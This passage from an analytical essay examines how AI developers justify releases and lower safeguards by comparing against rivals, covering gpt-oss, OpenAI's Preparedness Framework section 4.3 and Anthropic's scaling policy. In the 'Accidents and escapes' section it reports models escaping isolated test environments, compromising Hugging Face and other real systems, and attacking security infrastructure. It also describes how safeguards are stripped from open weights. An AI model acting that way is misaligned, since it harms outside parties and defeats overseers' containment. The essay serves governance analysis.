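| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all three |

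The retrained model beat o3 by one point on the test of practical know-how and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On those, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1.

These comparisons probably overstate what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss and gave it web browsing, but they did not retrain the other open models, which also had no browsing in the four main tests. An attacker could improve those models too. When the researchers tested the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing, some other open model already scored at or near its level on most tests.

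For hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model only with o3, because they judged that even the best released models were well below the High threshold. The retrained model came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level competition puzzles, but they estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. No model completed an attack unaided on any of five simulated networks. The hacking assessment therefore did not use the marginal criterion, which these low scores made unnecessary.

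### Which baseline carried the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither retrained version reached High. As far as the published documents show, OpenAI's policy would have allowed the release on that finding alone. But Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small based on both the model's own capability level and how it compared with other open models. They gave the comparison with other models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. The permanence of a release could equally be a reason to give its total risk more weight, since the model will still be available when other circumstances have changed.

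The floating baseline moved during the assessment. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 to the comparison when they came out. SecureBio's tests, the only ones done with an outside partner, were already finished, so they left out the two new models and show gpt-oss slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's own follow-up tests showed that the new models roughly matched gpt-oss. An assessment completed a few weeks earlier would have reported that gpt-oss was somewhat ahead of every open model. OpenAI would probably have released it anyway, since a lead of three to five points is modest.

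Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the comparison "a moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* and note that OpenAI had postponed the release in July for more safety testing. Under a floating baseline, such a delay has the side effect of making the model easier to approve.

On paper, OpenAI already defined High capability against a pre-AI baseline, the tools of 2021. But none of its tests measured how much better novices do with gpt-oss than with those tools, so they can't directly show whether that baseline would have given a different answer. OpenAI relied on benchmarks instead, some of which included expert scores. Those scores are a reasonable substitute because they do not rise when a rival releases a model. The retrained model beat experts on written questions about biological threats but did worse than they did at correcting protocols. It may have reached High capability,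 or come close, if that means beating experts on most tests, but not if it means beating them on every test.

OpenAI has not said publicly which of these it means. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the retraining method before the release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. METR describes o3 as close to High, with scores above the experts' on three of four biology tests. OpenAI had already treated another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July. The retrained gpt-oss was therefore close to the High threshold, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it reached it.

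A pre-AI baseline would almost certainly have reversed the answer to the question about advancing the frontier. Nobody in 2021 could download a program that outscored experts on questions about making biological threats. gpt-oss greatly extended what a person could run on their own hardware compared with 2021, but extended it very little compared with July 2025. A different answer need not have stopped the release, since a model can go far beyond the tools of 2021 and still fall short of High, but OpenAI could not have argued that the release changed little.

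### gpt-oss becomes part of the baseline

Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Both companies had published open models before, so gpt-oss probably did not cause these releases, but the new models still became part of the baseline for judging later ones.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares an open-weight programming model with an "ecosystem baseline" of gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. The new model solved 10 of 40 hacking puzzles, against 11 for gpt-oss, 10 for Qwen3-Coder and 7 for Llama. None of the four broke into any of ten practice machines. In biology, the new model scored at or below the level of the others. Meta concluded that the new model posed no frontier risks beyond those in the current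 ecosystem, and gave this as its reason for releasing the weights.

Meta's model would very likely have passed an absolute criterion as well, given how badly all four models did at hacking. Comparing the model only with existing ones is more worrying, because the same argument would work just as well if all four were dangerous. Meta also assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in AI development, so it did not retrain its model as an attacker would, although OpenAI had made such retraining central to its own case. With only 40 puzzles, Meta could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

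Meta's baseline included its Llama 4 series. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta had released the series without publicly assessing it against the company's own safety policy. A floating baseline includes such models along with carefully tested ones.

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model presented no risk of material uplift "beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". The card's benchmark table includes newer open models, such as Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but not gpt-oss. The baseline had risen a long way in a year. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Thinking Machines also used data from an earlier open model, Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of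 Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Thinking Machines adopted OpenAI's method of retraining a model as an attacker might, and four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Thinking Machines published two weeks after the model, calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

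GLM-5.3 would have had more trouble with a test like OpenAI's. According to figures reproduced by noze, it more than doubled the exploitation benchmark results of GLM-5.2, which had probably been the best open model two months before. Z.ai delayed the weights and then published them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Once published, even a model that would fail a test like OpenAI's becomes part of the baseline.

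None of these companies needed gpt-oss to publish, and they might have used another justification. Still, the sequence resembles one that Wallace and colleagues warned of when they released their results. They wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could push abilities to High or beyond without any single large step.

### Why nobody can take the weights back

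In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. GPT-4o is a closed model, so OpenAI controlled access to it and could withdraw the faulty version from everyone by going back to the previous one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could have published a corrected version and asked websites to remove the old one. The old version would have been harder to find, but existing copies would have kept working, and their owners could have ignored the correction.

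Attackers in particular have no reason to install a fix. Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards after the release. People who want one don't need the skill to make it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish it for ordinary users to download. (The authors work for Z.ai and for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety.) The original developer cannot see any of this use or block an account.

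The model can also become more dangerous after its release. OpenAI tested what one kind of attacker could achieve with the methods of mid-2025, but the weights will remain available as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. METR notes that its review excluded scenarios such as a biology start-up substantially retraining gpt-oss and publishing the result for others to build on.

An attacker can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can restore knowledge it never learned. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved some other biological data. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biological data had not been reduced in this way. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced such knowledge, so how the data is filtered may matter.

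Access through a company's servers also has weaknesses. Users can trick a closed model into answering, and withdrawing the model does not erase what they have already learned from it. But the company can still limit further harm, as Anthropic could when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026.

How hard an open release is to reverse in practice depends partly on the model's size. Anyone whose computer has 16 gigabytes of memory can run gpt-oss-20b, and no authority could find all the copies. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even when compressed, so most people will use it through a hosting company, which can refuse service. Pressure on hosts could therefore reduce casual misuse of the largest models, but not misuse by a well-funded group with its own machines.

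### What open weights are good for

Tse and colleagues group the benefits of open models under transparency, research, wider use and the spread of power. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model. A hospital can keep patient data on its own computers, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt the model to it. Countries and small firms depend less on a handful of companies. OpenAI hoped gpt-oss would bring similar benefits to global health, where cost and privacy often rule out a closed service. The larger gpt-oss model did almost as well as o3 on a test of health conversations.

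Some of the benefits concern safety. Thinking Machines points out that studying open weights showed researchers how shallow refusal training is. OpenAI later used the gpt-oss weights to build gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that help enforce content policies.

All of this is hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national income. They concede that there are few studies of open-weight AI. Estimates for open-source software may also apply poorly to open-weight models, which nobody fully understands and which a company can't inspect and repair line by line.

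The marginal argument applies to benefits as well as risks. If three other open models could already do nearly everything gpt-oss could, then gpt-oss added little danger, but also less benefit than a list of the advantages of openness suggests. It did have some distinct benefits, since it was compact, came with an unusually detailed safety study, and let researchers examine a model OpenAI had trained. But people who wanted a capable open model in August 2025 already had several to choose from, so waiting a few more months would have done most of them little harm.

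### Releasing in stages

A developer can keep the decision reversible for longer by first offering the model through its own servers and watching how people use it. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a limited group, including defenders who need time to repair their systems, and then opening monitored access to the public. Customers could also retrain the model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. The developer would publish the weights later only if the evidence supported it.

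For gpt-oss, this would have meant either hosting the model on OpenAI's servers before August or releasing the weights later. The retraining service would have been especially informative, since OpenAI could have observed how real customers modified the model, on a large scale, in addition to simulating one attacker. Thinking Machines doesn't specify what evidence should justify each step. It also released Inkling's weights on launch day, because the model added no material risk to what was already available. By the same reasoning, gpt-oss could have skipped the public stages. If developers reserve those stages for models that exceed the open baseline, fewer models will need them as the baseline rises.

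*Beyond the Binary*, which Özcan and colleagues published six days before gpt-oss was released, proposes that the conditions for release should depend on demonstrated safety. Their later article suggests that only verified users might receive the weights of some advanced models, for approved purposes. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have had to meet a shared standard instead of its own undisclosed thresholds, but no such standard existed in August 2025. METR had only reviewed the method, under a nondisclosure agreement, and had not judged whether OpenAI should release the weights. Applying the proposal immediately would have delayed gpt-oss indefinitely while less cautious developers carried on. It would help later, if DeepSeek and Alibaba had to meet the same standard.

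Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish the full weights of green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer loses control of it. OpenAI applied the same High threshold to gpt-oss as to its closed models. With a lower threshold, gpt-oss might well have been yellow, because an attacker could bring it roughly level with o3, and OpenAI would have had to begin with restricted access.

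However, Tse and colleagues' framework also recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. The retrained gpt-oss trailed o3 on most tests, and ChatGPT Agent was stronger still, so OpenAI could have argued for the lighter measures. The closed frontier also keeps moving. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, would call for close scrutiny today, but a model with the same abilities could qualify for lighter measures in a year or two. Tse and colleagues recognise the danger of small increases that compound, and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change, but they do not propose a fixed limit on the total increase.

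## OpenAI's rule for lowering safeguards when a rival's are weaker

When OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss, it compared the model's abilities with those of other open models. Under its general risk policy, OpenAI may also lower the protection it requires for its own models, including closed ones, if a rival has an equally dangerous model with weaker protection.

The rule is section 4.3 of the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had no such rule. The framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and it tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards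 that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

### Thresholds with dates

In biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so the result would be the same even if rival chatbots offered identical help.

For AI research, a model is High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if, for example, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. This baseline is fixed but not pre-AI, since OpenAI's researchers presumably used the company's models in 2024. The fixed date still matters because yearly gains compound.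 If AI made research 30% faster every year, the speed-up would be only 30% relative to the year before, but relative to 2024 it would pass fivefold in the seventh year.

OpenAI's hacking thresholds have no baseline date. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI describes what such a model could do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. One could argue that some open model has already removed those bottlenecks, but whether a new model can automate such an attack doesn't depend on what its rivals can do.

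OpenAI also uses a pre-AI baseline to decide which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if people could not cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. The spread of AI models therefore cannot disqualify a danger.

### What section 4.3 allows

Rivals matter at the next stage, when OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards must be. It may adjust the required level in one of the three areas under four conditions:

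1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.
2. OpenAI judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

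Suppose OpenAI has a biology model that is High by the 2021 standard, and OpenAI requires safeguards that stop 95 out of 100 dangerous requests. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40. OpenAI's model is still High, because the tools of 2021 have not changed, and OpenAI must still report on its safeguards. But safeguards that stop 41 requests would now satisfy the fourth condition. If someone then publishes an equally capable open-weight model and users strip out its refusals, stopping one request in 100 would be enough. OpenAI does not express safeguards as a single percentage, so these numbers only illustrate the rule.

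In that situation, only the second condition keeps the safeguards in place, and how well it does so depends largely on how OpenAI interprets it. OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase or specify the date from which it would measure one. If it measured from the current level of risk each time, the condition would be a marginal criterion with a floating baseline, and small increases could compound.

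Section 4.2 gives OpenAI a less conspicuous way to lower safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", along with public evidence of the safeguards on them. The four conditions don't apply here. The group could accept weaker safeguards because rivals' are weak and record an ordinary finding that they are sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to announce anything. But the group doesn't have to reason this way, and it could equally treat a more dangerous world as a reason for more care.

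An announcement that OpenAI has lowered its requirements is also hard to check unless people know what it required before. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI gives many examples of safeguards in an appendix, but explicitly does not treat them as a checklist.

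### The framework in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have used section 4.3 so far. It would have to announce any use, and its announcements in 2026 were of stronger safeguards.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026, the month it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on the British AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks. OpenAI could plausibly have used the rule then, by arguing that another developer had released a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company instead strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch after February. On a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%.

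Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had separately paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient, and two days later it released the model. One can dispute whether a partial pause counts as a halt. Neither the August announcements nor *Path to Astra* cites a rival's weaker safeguards to justify any decision.

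OpenAI's critics have mostly objected to how it interprets other parts of the framework. In February a watchdog accused it of breaking California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and that this model lacked the autonomy (Fortune, 2026). It also said that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. If OpenAI can decide that a safeguard doesn't apply, it has little need for a clause that lets it lower the safeguard.

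In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It repeats the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons but omits the 2024 baseline for research, and its new tiers for loss of control compare models with human experts instead. The document has no clause about rivals' weaker safeguards, although OpenAI's risk assessments may draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models".

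That omission did not repeal section 4.3, because OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new document. The new document could still limit section 4.3, because OpenAI commits there not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, even if rivals' models are worse. However, it doesn't give a number for what is acceptable.

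OpenAI may change or drop the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. In early September, OpenAI was still applying the 2025 thresholds to Astra.

### Four other companies

Other companies also compare their models with rivals' models, but not always at the same stage. Williams and colleagues collected the wordings below in October 2025 in their brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit.

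| Company | What other developers' models can change | How |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires above a fixed threshold | It may adjust them if a rival lacks comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | The recommended security against theft of a model | It may adjust the level if public models of similar ability have weaker security |
| Meta | Whether a model reaches the highest risk level | The model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
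| Microsoft | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | It considers the uplift over available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Whether a model crosses the threshold | The model must give uplift beyond public research or existing tools |

At Meta and Microsoft, and possibly at Amazon, a rival's release can keep a model below the threshold, so the company never has to decide how strong its safeguards should be. OpenAI's structure is better in this respect because its model is still officially classified as dangerous, and outsiders can ask what OpenAI is doing about it.

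Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its framework, where it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the narrower provision on security. For misuse, this provision makes sense when the other model is open-weight, since a thief gains little by stealing capabilities that anyone can download. The argument is weaker if "publicly available" includes closed models that people can only query, because those weights are still secret.

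### Confirming that a rival is weaker

OpenAI's first two conditions require knowledge that may be hard to get. Williams and colleagues divide the task into three steps: the company must determine whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are equivalent to its own, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same.

Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before establishing whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival's model may have to rely on published scores, which can come from different tests or overstate the model's capabilities.

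In the second step, the company has to assess safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Testing the rival's model from outside does not reveal all of them, and two developers can achieve the same protection in different ways. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's.

Errors at these steps would not cancel out, because the clause takes effect only when OpenAI judges a rival's safeguards to be weak. If that judgment is wrong, OpenAI may still lower its own safeguards, and competitive pressure makes this mistake more tempting. Wrongly judging a rival's safeguards to be strong would leave OpenAI's in place, which would be an unnecessary burden on the company.

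Both steps are much easier when the rival's model is open-weight, because OpenAI can test it directly. But open-weight models also have the weakest safeguards, so rigorous confirmation is easiest in the cases where staying "more protective" than the rival requires the fewest safeguards.

### When attackers don't switch

The third step depends on how people would misuse the models. Williams and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the argument that denying terrorists help is pointless if they can already get it from an unprotected model. Attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no advantage from using both models rather than one. The brief rates the first two assumptions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

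Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Thirty know of an unprotected rival model and can run it, and the other seventy use only OpenAI's. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts, the rival's model helps 30 people and OpenAI's helps three or four. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards so that they stop 60%, its model helps 28, and the total rises from about 34 to 58. OpenAI's model is still far more protective than the rival's, but the change increases the number of people who get help by more than two thirds. The total stays the same only if all 100 would have used the rival's model anyway.

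This is more realistic in some areas than in others. Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to get around GLM-5.2's limits the month it was released, so awareness spreads quickly among them. But OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices. A person with only basic technical training is less likely than a professional criminal to know which model is most dangerous, or to manage to run a large one.

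Attackers can also combine models. They might use an unprotected model for the steps that a stronger closed model refuses, and the closed model for the rest. Lowering the closed model's safeguards then adds to the danger even when every attacker already has the unprotected model.

### Accidents and escapes

The total risk from accidents depends on how many people use a badly protected model. Williams and colleagues mention chatbots that worsen delusions, assist suicide attempts or give bad health advice. If one company weakens its protections against these and a second company follows, the second company's users become exposed too. The objection is sound, but it barely applies to section 4.3, which covers only OpenAI's three tracked areas and harm on a far larger scale.

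Loss of control is more relevant because OpenAI requires some High models and all Critical models to have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. A poorly contained model adds to this risk even if a rival's model is already poorly contained. If each such model independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 2% with two models and 9.6% with ten. Escaped models might also exchange code or strategies, which would increase the risk further.

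Incidents at two companies in 2026 showed that weak containment at one does not make weak containment at the other harmless. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to attack. Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

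A company can also reduce this risk on its own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability elsewhere. Still, if the improvement is even partly real, it reduces the danger from OpenAI's models whatever its rivals do.

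The argument about weaker rivals therefore supports, at most, lowering safeguards against misuse. But Section 4.3 applies to all the safeguards required in an area, including those against a model acting on its own. OpenAI could exclude safeguards of that kind and keep the part of the clause that has a reasonable justification.

### The companies' case

A company in OpenAI's position could reply that safeguards are expensive and that keeping ones that protect nobody is wasteful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. *Path to Astra* warns customers that the checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If attackers have an equally good model without such checks, the checks mostly hinder defenders.

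This situation is also likely to recur. In its plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that advanced abilities tend to spread quickly as techniques circulate and competitors adapt. The AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, which supports this. A rule that didn't account for other models would require a company to guard each ability indefinitely, even after anyone could download it.

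The clause might discourage rivals from cutting their safeguards, since they would gain less if OpenAI could cut its own in response. Publishing the conditions in advance is also more honest than promising fixed safeguards and abandoning them under pressure.

Other fields offer precedents for and against the rule. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has killed more passengers. But they note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, biosecurity experts may consider the added risk of one more fairly low. The virus comparison fits misuse better, because an attacker can choose among models, whereas one airline's poor safety does not endanger another's passengers. For accidents and loss of control, the airline comparison fits better. The laboratories also work under strict outside supervision,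 which AI companies mostly lack.

The brief adds two reasons why lowering safeguards might not serve a company's own interests. First, customers and skilled employees may prefer a company they trust. Second, the company might be held liable for harm even if a rival's weaker safeguards would have allowed it anyway. For example, if a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease, each mine can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, but some courts would hold all five liable. A company that had recognised a danger, installed safeguards and then removed them would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The brief only suggests how courts might reason and does not offer a full legal analysis.

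### Where the slide stops

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which safety standards could erode. In a race to the bottom, one developer drops its safeguards and many others quickly follow. In the slower way, each company makes changes that seem negligible, and these add up without anyone noticing. OpenAI wrote the requirement to stay "more protective" than the rival expressly to prevent a race to the bottom.

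If all developers followed OpenAI's rule and could measure one another's safeguards perfectly, the rule would limit how far safeguards could fall, but the developer with the weakest safeguards would set that limit. It would have no weaker rival, so it could not lower its own safeguards. The others could lower theirs only to just above its level. For example, if five developers have safeguards that stop 95 dangerous requests in 100, and a sixth has safeguards that stop 40, the five could all drop to 41.

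Safeguards keep falling if developers underestimate one another's. Suppose two developers both start at 90, and each underestimates the other by ten points and stays one point above its estimate. The first believes the second is at 80 and comes down to 81. The second then believes the first is at 71 and comes down to 72. The first then goes to 63, and so on, even though each believes it is the more careful one. OpenAI's promise to share information about its safeguards would help if its rivals did the same.

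The requirement also does little to stop small increases from slowly accumulating. Several companies could each make changes too small to call meaningful, and the increases would compound as they do under the 10% rule, even if no company fell to the level of the weakest developer.

Because the clause requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards above the rival's, OpenAI may have to raise them again if a closed rival improves its protection. The developer of an open-weight model cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. So once an open-weight model without effective safeguards has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards is in practice permanent, and almost any safeguard is "more protective" than none.

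OpenAI could prevent this by committing to minimum safeguards that it would keep whatever its rivals did. It would then accept the competitive disadvantage that the clause lets it avoid, unless its rivals had to meet the same minimum. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to impose safety and security requirements on all frontier developers. A legal minimum would remove much of the reason for section 4.3 where it bound rival companies, but the reason would remain for models already in circulation and developers beyond the law's reach.

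## Anthropic's policy: from an emergency exception to industry-wide conditions

In October 2024, Anthropic added a clause to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that let it loosen its safeguards if a rival's were weak, six months before OpenAI adopted a similar clause. The RSP dates from September 2023 and was the first policy of its kind. Its clause about other developers began as an exception for emergencies and later covered ordinary competition. Anthropic dropped the clause in February 2026, when it stopped promising the safeguards that might have required an exception.

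### From a bad actor to any competitor

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It set an absolute requirement that Anthropic pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of ability and the company did not have the matching safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the requirement as absolute. In its summary, Anthropic promises not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

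*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, traces the exceptions to this promise. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop them. Anthropic would have justified moving faster on the grounds that its own model could prevent something worse, rather than that the model added little risk.

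Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or Anthropic's model to help anyone's defence. This added a marginal criterion with a floating baseline to the policy, although only in a footnote.

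### Version 3.0 reverses the default

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of its policy. It contains one set of safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain whatever other companies do, and another that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic also removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

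For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plan keeps the ASL-3 protections it switched on in May 2025. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), checks on users who want exemptions, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

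As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not keep up. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It can therefore stay at the lower level without giving a reason, whereas the old policy would have required it to cite a competitor's weaker safeguards.

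The unconditional part of Anthropic's policy is still an advantage over OpenAI's framework, because it sets a minimum that does not fall when a rival does worse. But that minimum is mostly a fixed set of safeguards, and the same safeguards leave more risk from theft as the models they protect become more capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that Anthropic still applies only ASL-3 security, which is not meant to stop states, although it now has an unreleased model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

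Anthropic has since amended the policy four times. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest on 2 December.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic describes a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back but each one loses by holding back alone. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

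Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons in its announcement of the rewrite. The capability thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable states, "currently not possible".

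The last reason is weaker than it looks, because a commitment to pause only makes a difference when the safeguards are missing. Dropping the commitment because safeguards may be unavailable removes it in the very case Anthropic wrote it for. A company would understandably want to be released from such a commitment, since if a safeguard is impossible, waiting for it means stopping indefinitely.

The remaining argument, about collective action, can support two claims. The first is that a single developer adds little to a risk that the others create anyway. The second is that the total risk would rise if this developer stopped. Anthropic needs the second claim to show that pausing could do harm.

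### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. That developer therefore adds 1.8 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the total, which is the ratio the commenter on *marginal risk is bs* expected.

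If each developer's risk is 30% instead, the total is 83%, and one developer adds only 7.2 percentage points, less than a tenth of the total. The reply to that commenter assumed even higher individual risks, so the two reached different answers.

The marginal figures also add up to less than the total, because the risks overlap. If each risk is 2%, the five marginal figures sum to 9.2 percentage points out of a total of 9.6. If each is 30%, they sum to 36 points out of 83, so more than half of the total risk is not counted in any of them.

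The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because developers train and test their models in similar ways and can make the same mistakes. Mowshowitz writes that when Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations after the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, it found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents in which a model hacked real websites. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 30% chance that all five developers share a flaw that would cause a catastrophe through any one of them. The total risk is then 30%, but each developer's marginal risk is zero, because the total would stay at 30% even if the other four stopped.

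So far the other developers have carried on exactly as before. In reality they may respond when one of them pauses, and the answer depends heavily on how. With an initial risk of 2% each, the possibilities look like this:

| What happens | Risk from each of the other four | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
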